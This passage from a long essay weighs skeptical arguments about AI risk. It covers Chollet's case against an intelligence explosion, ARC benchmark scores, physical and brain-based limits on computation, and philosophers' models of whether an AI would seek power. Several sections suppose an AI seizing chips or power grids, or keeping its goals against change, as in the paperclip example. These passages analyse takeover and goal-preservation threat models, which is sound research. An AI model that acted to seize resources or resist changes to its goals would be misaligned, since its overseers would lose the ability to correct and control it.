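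Two of the outside arguments count as evidence. Most people who predicted that the world was about to be transformed have been wrong, so a new prediction like this should start with a low probability. MIRI accepted that a strange idea deserves some initial suspicion, but held that the suspicion should fade once you have heard the arguments. Cegłowski had anticipated this reply by citing the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man read alternative histories by cranks and found each of them convincing, although they contradicted one another. Someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a subject shouldn't change their mind much when an argument seems good. MIRI had no real answer to that point, though it applies to people who can't check the argument and doesn't excuse experts from checking it.

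The other is his description of AI risk as "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it was fun to think about and impossible to test. MIRI conceded that the difficulty of testing was a huge problem. The criticism was fair in 2016 but is much weaker now, because researchers can observe how AI agents behave when a rule or a person obstructs their task.

Though his tone was mocking, Cegłowski was making a claim about priorities. He wanted programmers to worry about surveillance and about careless people building immoral behavior into automated systems. MIRI thought attention to one danger would probably draw attention to the other, but gave no evidence for this.

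It did list five beliefs and said that giving up any one of them would make it much more sympathetic to his arguments. One, which Chollet argued against, was that computing ability can feed back into self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.

### Chollet on why intelligence would not explode

Chollet published his essay in November 2017. His website lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", though early respondents called it "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". "Implausibility" fits his evidence better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answered it passage by passage about a week later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

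Chollet first argued that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, intelligence is always specialized, whether for living as an octopus or as a human. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky's answer uses coin flips. Suppose you know nothing about a coin, which may be biased, and you have seen M heads and N tails. An old rule due to Laplace gives the probability that the next flip is heads as

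(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of tails at 1/6. After a thousand heads in a row, it puts the chance of heads at 1001/1002. A method that always puts the chance of heads at 73% is perfect if that is the coin's true rate, but Laplace's rule nearly matches it within a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the fixed method is badly wrong and Laplace's rule still works. A person is more general still, and can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule would treat as a coin with a one-third chance of heads.

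Yudkowsky is completely right on this point. The theorem averages over every possible sequence, including all those in which a thousand heads don't help predict the next flip. Our world has patterns, so some methods are more general than others in it.

Chollet next argued that intelligence alone doesn't give great power. If it did, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and control their surroundings, and mostly they don't. Yudkowsky replied that people differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds. The fact that even the smartest chimpanzees haven't built a rocket doesn't mean that no human can reach the Moon.

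That is a good objection to the inference, but the Moon is an awkward example for Yudkowsky. Chollet pointed out that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing, little knowledge and perhaps 5,000 words of language. People then had roughly the same brains as we do, but they did not reach the Moon. The ability to do so came from what Chollet calls externalized intelligence, the books, tools and institutions that a civilization accumulates. Cegłowski had made the same point by imagining Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, where they would need centuries to make another chip.

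Human abilities depend on both a human brain and a human culture, which leaves open how much of that culture an AI would have to build for itself. MIRI had told Cegłowski that an AI could start with humanity's accumulated knowledge and copy each new skill to every machine it ran on. This reply is strong for knowledge, which software can absorb, but weak for chip factories, because copying a program doesn't produce them.

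Chollet concluded that since it takes a civilization to build an AI, no single AI will build a better one. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Go, which people had studied together for centuries. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero taught itself the game in three days and surpassed every human player. This refutes any general rule that one system can't outdo the combined efforts of humanity. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can quickly play millions of games against itself. AI research requires experiments that take time and computing power.

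Chollet had claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose minds ran 1,000 times faster, and guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold, because they would still have to wait for computers. The figure is a guess, but Chollet's claim requires almost no speedup, which is hard to believe. Still, by Yudkowsky's estimate, the kind of bottleneck Chollet described would reduce a 1,000-fold gain in thinking speed to a 50-fold gain in progress.

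Chollet's last argument was historical. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, and the resources put into it have grown exponentially. Yet he judged that physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. He argued that as one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. In an interview on the AI Podcast, *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but said that it typically doesn't lead to an explosion.

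Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been linear, and blamed human bureaucracy. But he rejected the wider claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, citing world GDP as a counterexample. He is right, but the world economy grows by only a few percent a year, so it isn't evidence for doubling times measured in weeks. Chollet's evidence is also shaky, because there is no agreed unit of scientific progress and whether it looks linear depends on how you score the discoveries. Neither man's historical evidence settles how fast AI research would go if AI did it. Economists have since tried to answer that question with formal models.

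### From the essay to the ARC tests

Unlike most participants in this debate, Chollet built a test. A few months before the essay, he had written that deep learning models could adapt only to situations very close to their training data, while people adapt quickly to radically new ones. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), first published in 2019, measures this difference. In a typical puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

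People find this fairly easy. Two people who tried the original private test scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, the organizers kept only puzzles that at least two untrained members of the public had solved.

AI models did very badly on ARC-AGI-2 at first. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By the end of that year the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, a result Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Small teams have nearly kept up. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the foundation's 2026 competition runs offline and scored 91.25%, up from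 24% for the previous year's winner.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts the solver in an unfamiliar game with no instructions, so it has to discover the goal by playing. Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch, and the best managed 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The scores then rose within months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
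|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.50% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ in the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher September score to this extra software. That is correct, but people playing the game also keep their train of thought between moves, so the adapted setup seems the fairer comparison with them.

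Chollet had argued in his essay that a brain's surroundings matter as much as the brain, and here the same model went from 62.7% to 99.9% when its surroundings changed. But the bottleneck in this case was a piece of software, and engineers removed it quickly.

Another result counts against both developers. ARC Prize had recorded how many actions about 500 members of the public needed for each level, and had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. But it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, in the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra had to learn by trying things itself, and it learned from less experience than people did. This weakens Cegłowski's argument that an AI would need a long childhood, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. It also contradicts the chapter *Future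 of AI* in Chollet's textbook, which describes language models as "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in their training data.

The speed surprised Chollet less than that passage suggests. In February 2026 he predicted that models would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and faster if the big labs targeted it directly, according to a post quoted on Hacker News. Labs may have targeted the test, which is one reason to be cautious about the scores. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called Astra's results impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But he said the key question was how robust the new ability is, and he expected trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

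In a report that had Chollet among its early reviewers, ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. The games are closed worlds with fixed mechanics, and doing well in them meets only part of that definition. In January 2025, in a comment Willison reproduces, Chollet had said that passing the first ARC test showed some ability to handle unfamiliar problems but "rather little" about how close a system was to human intelligence.

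Chollet has never treated AGI as impossible. In 2024 he complained that OpenAI had set back progress toward it by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He has since co-founded a company, Ndea, and says his main research interest is algorithms capable of general intelligence. When he wrote about the dangers of AI in 2018, he warned against companies using it to manipulate their users.

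None of the ARC scores is evidence of an intelligence explosion, since people designed and trained the models that earned them. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for recursive self-improvement, which Chollet said in his essay would not cause such an explosion.

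## How much computation physics allows, compared with the brain

Chollet and Cegłowski doubted that AI would improve itself quickly. Some skeptics go further and say that chips and energy cannot supply enough computation for superintelligence, however good the software gets. Physicists can estimate the maximum computation possible, but testing this claim also requires an estimate of how much computation intelligence needs. The usual comparison is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

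### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always costs energy. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without checking which it was. Two possible states of the machine have become one. By the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder can't fall, so the machine has to push the difference into its surroundings as heat. The least heat it can give off for each bit is

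E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Nvidia's H100, a leading data-center chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. Each operation uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. That comparison overstates the room for improvement, because each operation involves many bits. A chip that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and keeps only a 16-bit answer erases 16 bits, because the answer alone isn't enough to recover both inputs. Counting those 16 bits, the chip uses about 15 million times the minimum. Real multipliers also erase many intermediate results, which reduces the ratio further.

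This limit applies only to erasing information, so a "reversible" computer that kept enough information to run every step backward could in principle avoid most of this energy use. But the known designs are slower and bulkier than ordinary chips and are easily disrupted by noise.

### Why silicon stops much sooner

Ordinary silicon chips will stop becoming more energy-efficient long before they get near Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient they can get. CMOS is the technology behind nearly all of today's processors, which use energy mainly to switch transistors and charge the wires between them. Transistors also leak some current when they aren't switching, but newer ones leak so little that the estimate can leave it out.

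A transistor needs roughly 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably despite thermal noise, and ordinary chips lose that energy every time a transistor switches. A simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation. Ho and colleagues assumed 30 switches per operation in the best case and 3,000 in the worst, because a working chip also needs circuits to control the arithmetic.

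For the wires, they calculated the energy per operation as

E = C × L × N × V²,

where C is the capacitance per meter of wire (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but capacitance per meter hardly changes with size and has not improved meaningfully in more than a decade. Lowering the voltage would help a great deal. If it goes too low, though, the circuit can no longer reliably tell "on" from "off". In theory transistors can still switch at 0.036 volts. Ho and colleagues thought 0.1 volts was about the lowest a practical chip could manage, compared with 0.7 today.

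Their central estimate for the best possible CMOS chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy needed for a multiplication grows with roughly the square of the number of bits, so this equals about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way. The energy efficiency of chips has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

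The estimate leaves out reversible chips, chips that compute with light and other departures from current technology. It is also a limit on computation per joule, so anyone who wants more total computation can buy more chips and electricity. In 2023, an H100 sold for about $30,000 and used only about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. Ho and colleagues concluded that if chips keep getting cheaper, the price of energy will eventually limit how cheap computing can get. That could make very large training runs unaffordable, but not physically impossible.

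### Counting what a brain does

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%.

He cautioned that such a number is an estimate of how much computation would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. If you want to build a brick bridge and the only existing bridge is made of steel, you can work out how many bricks would do the work of that steel, but you still won't know the fewest you could use.

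Most of his work went into deciding what to count. Neurons signal by firing brief electrical spikes, which reach other neurons through connections called synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith estimated that each receives a spike between once a second and once every ten seconds. If a spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, one operation per spike is enough. Other choices give very different totals:

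| What the estimate counts | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| One operation for each spike reaching a synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| 100 operations for each such spike | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ |
| One operation per synapse every millisecond, spike or no spike | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| A seven-layer neural network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ |
| The random behavior of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The seven-layer figure comes from a 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, including its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. The network needed seven layers and roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell. When the researchers removed the effect of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

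This is evidence that dendrites do something complicated. Carlsmith gave it limited weight, partly because the experimenters thought a smaller network would probably work. He also pointed out that predicting a system, such as a hurricane, may take a supercomputer even though the system can't do what a supercomputer does.

His best argument against the high estimates applies the same method to a chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. An engineer who didn't know how it worked might allow one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so that estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Neuroscientists know far less about brains than engineers know about chips, so they could be making the same mistake when they count synapses. They could also be underestimating,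 if the computation that matters happens inside the cell.

If 10¹⁵ is right, a single H100 already does as much arithmetic as a brain, though it draws about 35 times the power. That would not mean one chip can do a person's job. Carlsmith assumed that memory and data transfer speed were no obstacle, but in practice they often are. He also left out training, which for AI takes far more computation than running the finished system.

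### Dettmers's estimate and Byrnes's reply

The deep learning researcher Tim Dettmers reached a skeptical conclusion from a far higher estimate. In a blog post on the brain and deep learning, Dettmers (2015) calculated that the brain performs at least 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about a million times Carlsmith's figure. He treated each neuron's dendrites as a convolution, a deep learning operation in which an image-recognition network slides a small grid of weights across its input. For a Purkinje cell, a very large neuron in the cerebellum at the back of the brain, he used a grid of about 10 by 1,000 by 5, representing branches, dendrites and time steps.

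He called the total a lower bound because he had left out gene regulation, signaling by proteins and much else. It was still almost two million times the speed of the fastest computer of 2013, which ran at about 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on practical work. Because of this gap and the difficulty of making many processors work together, he concluded that a technological singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by AI, was unlikely in this century.

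Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and the brain, replied in 2021. He disputed the claim that running the brain's algorithms takes at least 10²¹ FLOP/s, but did not challenge Dettmers's forecasts about computers. In December 2025 he added that he no longer stood by many details of his opening section but was more confident than ever in his argument about the brain.

Byrnes is right to object to "at least". The computation needed to imitate a mechanism in detail is enough to do the mechanism's job, so it sets an upper bound on what the job requires. An argument for impossibility needs a lower bound, and in the V100 example the detailed count is too high by a factor of 200,000.

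Dettmers anticipated this objection. He thought it arrogant to claim that engineers could do with less when nobody knew how the brain learns. He argued that evolution would have favored brains that got the most out of each calorie, because large brains need a lot of food. He saw some truth in the comparison with airplanes, which fly well without copying every detail of a bird, but asked how anyone would know which details of the brain to leave out. That is a fair engineering question, but failing to answer it doesn't make his estimate a minimum, and AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics on existing computers.

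Physical limits also suggest that Dettmers's number is too high. At body temperature, Landauer's limit allows the brain's 20 watts to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith calculated that if the brain did ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, this would allow roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s with ideal circuits and 10¹⁹ with multipliers of current design. To reach Dettmers's "lower bound", the brain would then have to compute at Landauer's limit, with almost no energy left for sending signals or keeping cells alive. This isn't a proof, because the brain doesn't do ordinary arithmetic and some of its processes might be close to reversible. But various experts told Carlsmith that the FLOP/s needed to match the brain are probably well below the number of bits it could erase each second, though not all those he consulted agreed.

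Nearly all of Dettmers's total comes from the cerebellum, which is another weakness of the estimate. Carlsmith notes that the cerebellum uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy. A very few people live without one, and according to some reports, which other researchers dispute, their intelligence is only mildly affected.

If Dettmers was right after all, matching one brain would take about a million H100s, drawing roughly 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. That would be an extremely expensive way to replace one person, but the obstacles would be money and electricity, and better chips would reduce the need for both.

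### If brains are already efficient

Jacob Cannell agrees with Dettmers that evolution optimized the brain well, but thinks the brain needs far less computation than Dettmers estimates. Cannell has a background in neuroscience, deep learning and programming graphics chips. In 2023 he used the brain's efficiency to argue against a sudden takeoff, in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a civilization within days or hours. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows.

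Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A machine a million times more efficient would use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation, only about 35 times the minimum for erasing a single bit. Since holding one bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times that minimum, he considers this efficiency out of reach for any computer that isn't reversible. He accepts that brains are far from the theoretical limit for reversible machines, but claims they are near a practical frontier, where an engineer can improve one thing, such as energy use, only by worsening another, such as speed or size.

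If he is right, an AI could not become vastly smarter overnight by discovering much better hardware. New chips take months or years to produce, so it would have to seize existing ones. Cannell estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. He also estimated that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and assumed that each further level would take ten times as many. An AI that controlled all of these chips for a week could not get even one level above human if the high estimate is right, but might gain three levels if the low one is.

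Better software could change this. Cannell thinks a sudden leap in software is also unlikely, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution repeatedly produced similar good designs, which AI researchers then rediscovered as neural networks.

Cannell's argument about hardware is the stronger half of his case. Yudkowsky had said that a chip can do a billion sequential steps in the time a neuron does 100, so a skilled builder could get general intelligence from fewer total operations than the brain uses. Cannell answers that a chip doing one thing at a time leaves most of its circuits idle, and that the leading AI systems are highly parallel. This describes current engineering well, but it doesn't rule out tasks that take less computation when done in sequence.

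The half about software is much less secure. Evolution searched for brains that a body could grow, feed and carry around, and that could learn from one lifetime's experience, so its results are little evidence about designs without those constraints. Cannell also acknowledged that his chip count would soon be out of date. With ten times as many chips, each round of training takes a tenth of the time.

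Efficiency matters less than it may seem, because a data center can use far more than the brain's 20 watts. A machine that used 35 times as much energy per operation as a brain could still do a million times more operations if someone paid for the power. Cannell's low estimate of how much computation the brain does also implies that human-level AI is easier to build, so skeptics who accept his conclusion about speed must also accept that step 1 is easier. He thinks a sudden takeoff is possible but unlikely. His conclusion is good news mainly because slower progress would give people a chance to learn from their failures.

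### How much room is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adds up the room for improvement in software and hardware. It is a self-described rough note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. The note measures progress in "effective compute", in which halving the computation that software needs for the same result counts as doubling the hardware.

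| Source of progress | Room left | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹² times | AI can learn far more efficiently than people do |
| Chip technology, current type | About 100 times | The estimate by Ho and colleagues |
| Chip technology, near Landauer's limit | About 10⁶ times in total | Around 10 bit erasures per operation |
| Chip production on Earth | About 10⁵ times | Much more solar power, and a larger share of electricity for AI |
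| Chip production in space | A further 10⁹ times | Capturing all the sun's energy |

Better software alone could multiply effective compute by 10¹², on these figures, and all three together by about 10²³ without leaving Earth.

Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and supposed that this share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of about 300,000-fold. The arithmetic is sound, but covering a large part of the planet with solar panels would take a very long time and a great deal of political permission, and the note deliberately sets human constraints aside.

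The software figure is the largest and the least certain. It starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ operations to train, and that each would be about as useful as one in a brain. By that estimate, software could become 10⁵ times more efficient before it matched human learning. The note then multiplies this by a further factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ for gains beyond the human level, arguing that people spend little of their lives on focused study and that evolution searches blindly. It uses the middle of that range.

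So the estimate is at least as uncertain as our knowledge of the brain. If people need a million times more computation than Carlsmith thinks, the factor of 10⁵ for catching up with them disappears. Part of the total also depends on how wasteful the starting model is, since a model trained with less computation would leave less to save. Cannell and Forethought disagree about how good a learner evolution produced, and neither has a measurement that settles it. Forethought also warns that progress could slow long before it reaches any physical limit, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Whether it would slow during an intelligence explosion depends on how much research is held up waiting for computation.

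The hardware numbers don't depend on that dispute. One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would supply this many brains' worth of arithmetic if all of it went to the chips:

| Chip | Brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith) | Brain needs 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (Dettmers) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, from 2023 | 1.4 million | 1.3 |
| Best possible CMOS chip (Ho and colleagues) | 290 million | 270 |

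Intelligence cannot grow without limit, but the limit would undermine step 2 only if it were close to human level, and nothing in the physics implies that it is. The brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on 20 watts in a space the size of a skull, and machines can be larger and use more power. Even on the estimate least favorable to AI, today's type of chip could eventually support hundreds of brains' worth of computation on the power from a single reactor.

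Two objections are better than the physical one. The first is that more computation may not produce much more intelligence. The second is that chips will stop improving, for practical and economic reasons, well before they reach their physical limits. Dettmers himself made the second in an essay of December 2025.

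## Philosophers on whether an advanced AI would seek power

An AI far more capable than people would be dangerous only if it also had bad goals and a reason to seek power. Those are steps 3 and 4 of the argument, and philosophers have published detailed objections to both in recent years. Some argue that a superintelligence would reconsider and abandon a destructive goal. Others accept that it might keep one, but doubt that it would seek power to achieve it.

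### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities, which would be much greater in a superintelligence. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a term partway through is invalid, even if each premise is true on its own.

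The argument could be fixed by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both. If it means general intelligence, they doubt premise 2, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, so something with greater general intelligence should be able to as well. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt premise 1. Go programs already beat every human player but threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to step outside the game and realize, for instance, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon can't find a principled reason why a machine that can think of this would be unable to think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

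They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the example works against them, because the general rethinks everything except whether her side should win, and so combines a very wide view with a fixed goal.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the narrow meaning is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that all intelligence serves some goal. A machine that is extremely good at achieving goals in the real world has to understand banks, bribes and people's moral beliefs, because all of these affect whether its plans work. That is enough to make it hard to control, and premise 2 was already about this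 kind of intelligence.

Such a machine could also reflect on its goal. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paper clips as possible and considers preserving ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by how many paper clips would result, and switching would mean fewer, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paper clip unless the first AI switched, and promised to make 10¹⁷ paper clips if it did, the first AI would switch because that would result in more paper clips.

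He treats moral thoughts similarly. A superintelligent Go player could consider the idea that killing everyone would be bad. It may correctly conclude that the idea is false if "bad" means winning fewer games, or accept the idea and carry on anyway if "bad" means causing more suffering than pleasure.

Häggström admits that this reply could fail if there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold. Even if they do, people might not be safe, because it might be morally better to replace us with something that feels more pleasure.

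Häggström shows that it is logically possible for a superintelligence to keep a terrible goal, which is all the orthogonality thesis claims. But he does not show that a real AI would have a single fixed goal to protect, and he leaves open whether people have final goals at all. An AI with goals as muddled as ours might well change them, though not necessarily for the better.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the claim that a rational agent would protect its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to one of its goals, because it no longer has that goal. This seems right about an agent whose goal has already changed, but it is less convincing about Häggström's paper clip maker, which decides whether to switch goals while it still wants paper clips and can foresee that switching would mean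 fewer of them.

Müller and Cannon say that they could well be wrong and that the stakes justify more work on the risk. They also think that a badly designed or badly used AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage.

### If an AI's desires were random

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the proponents an extreme version of step 3, in which we know nothing about what a superintelligence wants and so treat its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he asks how strongly we should then expect it to seek power.

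Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to an AI if it had it from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue power, given what it would have to give up and the chance of failure. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take. People who argue that an AI would seek power need the second claim to predict what it will do, but they often argue only for the first.

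Gallow calls his imaginary superintelligence Sia. Take every way the world could turn out, and let D(W) be a number that says how well world W satisfies Sia's desires. Let P_A(W) be the probability of W if Sia performs act A. The expected utility of A is then

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W),

summed over all the worlds, and Sia performs the act for which this is highest. We don't know the numbers D(W), so Gallow makes three assumptions about them. We expect the same value for every world, each value is as likely to fall a certain distance above that expectation as below it, and learning one value tells us nothing about the others.

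It follows that for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. If its only options were to seize the power grid or leave it alone, it would have a 50% chance of seizing it. That chance is not reassuring, but it does not show a tendency to seek power.

With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. Suppose it can carry on with its work, ask its owners for more computers, or try to seize them. Carrying on and asking each lead to one known outcome, while the attempt to seize computers succeeds half the time. If the values D(W) all follow the same bell curve, the value of the attempt is the average of two independent numbers. Averages vary less than single numbers, so the attempt is less likely to have the highest value. Sia has about a 30% chance of trying to seize the computers and about a 35% chance of choosing each of the other options. Gallow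 proves more generally that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

Now suppose that success would also let Sia choose among ten outcomes that it otherwise couldn't reach. It would pick the best one, which makes success worth much more, and the probability that it makes the attempt rises to almost 60%. This illustrates another of Gallow's results, that Sia leans toward choices that allow for more choices later. In his own example, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either wait or take that day's prize, which ends the game. If there are ten prizes, Sia takes the first only if it prefers that prize to the other nine, so it waits with a probability of 90%.

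Gallow also finds that Sia will often tend to keep its desires. Suppose that if Sia keeps its present desires, it will later choose freely between *a* and *b*, but if it changes them, it will certainly choose *a*. Sia is then comparing the better of two outcomes with a single outcome. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be the best, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Even a preference for having more choices can work against survival. For example, Sia might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, after which it gets the same choice again if it is still alive. Most possible plans involve playing at least once, so Sia would probably play if it settled on a complete plan in advance.

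Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence is "mostly false" as a general thesis, though it contains some truth. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

The weak point is the assumption that Sia's attitude to one world is unrelated to its attitude to any other. An agent that only wants paper clips likes every world with a million of them about equally, whether or not it bought a factory. The factory is useful because it leads to more of the worlds the agent already likes. Desires drawn at random, as Gallow draws them, are almost never like this. A typical Sia's attitude to making a million paper clips with a factory is unrelated to its attitude to making them without one, so owning a factory can't reliably help it.

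Gallow models desires this way because real choices differ in such details. An AI that values the activity of calculating digits of pi, for example, might hate to stop and take over the world. But most goals people would give an AI are mainly about results, and for those his model understates the appeal of resources.

### Tarsney's partial defense

The philosopher Christian Tarsney agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that power is useful for most goals, and he supplies part of one in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Like Gallow, he imagines an agent with random goals that maximizes expected utility. But in his model, different choices can lead to the same final outcome, and the agent cares only about the outcome. This is the main reason his results are more favorable to step 4 than Gallow's.

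He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes or, more exactly, a wide range of probabilities for each outcome. "Wide" can mean several things, so he tests four definitions. In each case the agent chooses between two positions, A and B:

| A gives more power than B if | Chance that a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| A allows everything B allows, and more | Over 50% |
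| A extends B's possibilities in every direction | 100% |
| A would allow everything B allows, and more, if some outcomes traded places | At least 50% |
| A would extend B's possibilities in every direction if some outcomes traded places | Over 50% |

These results give some support to the usual examples. An agent that survives can normally produce whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. Money or energy might extend its possibilities in every direction, in which case it would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get them.

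But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which a randomly chosen agent would prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers A, where it can be sure of avoiding the one it dislikes. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers B, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position gives the agent more power overall, and we can't predict its choice without knowing something about its goals.

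This problem shrinks when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome. Almost every agent in Tarsney's model would want that power, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt required giving up a great deal. If future AI systems live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people come nowhere near absolute power, his theorems predict much less.

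Steps 4 and 5 are therefore connected. The weaker someone expects AI to be, the less reason they have to think it would try to take over.

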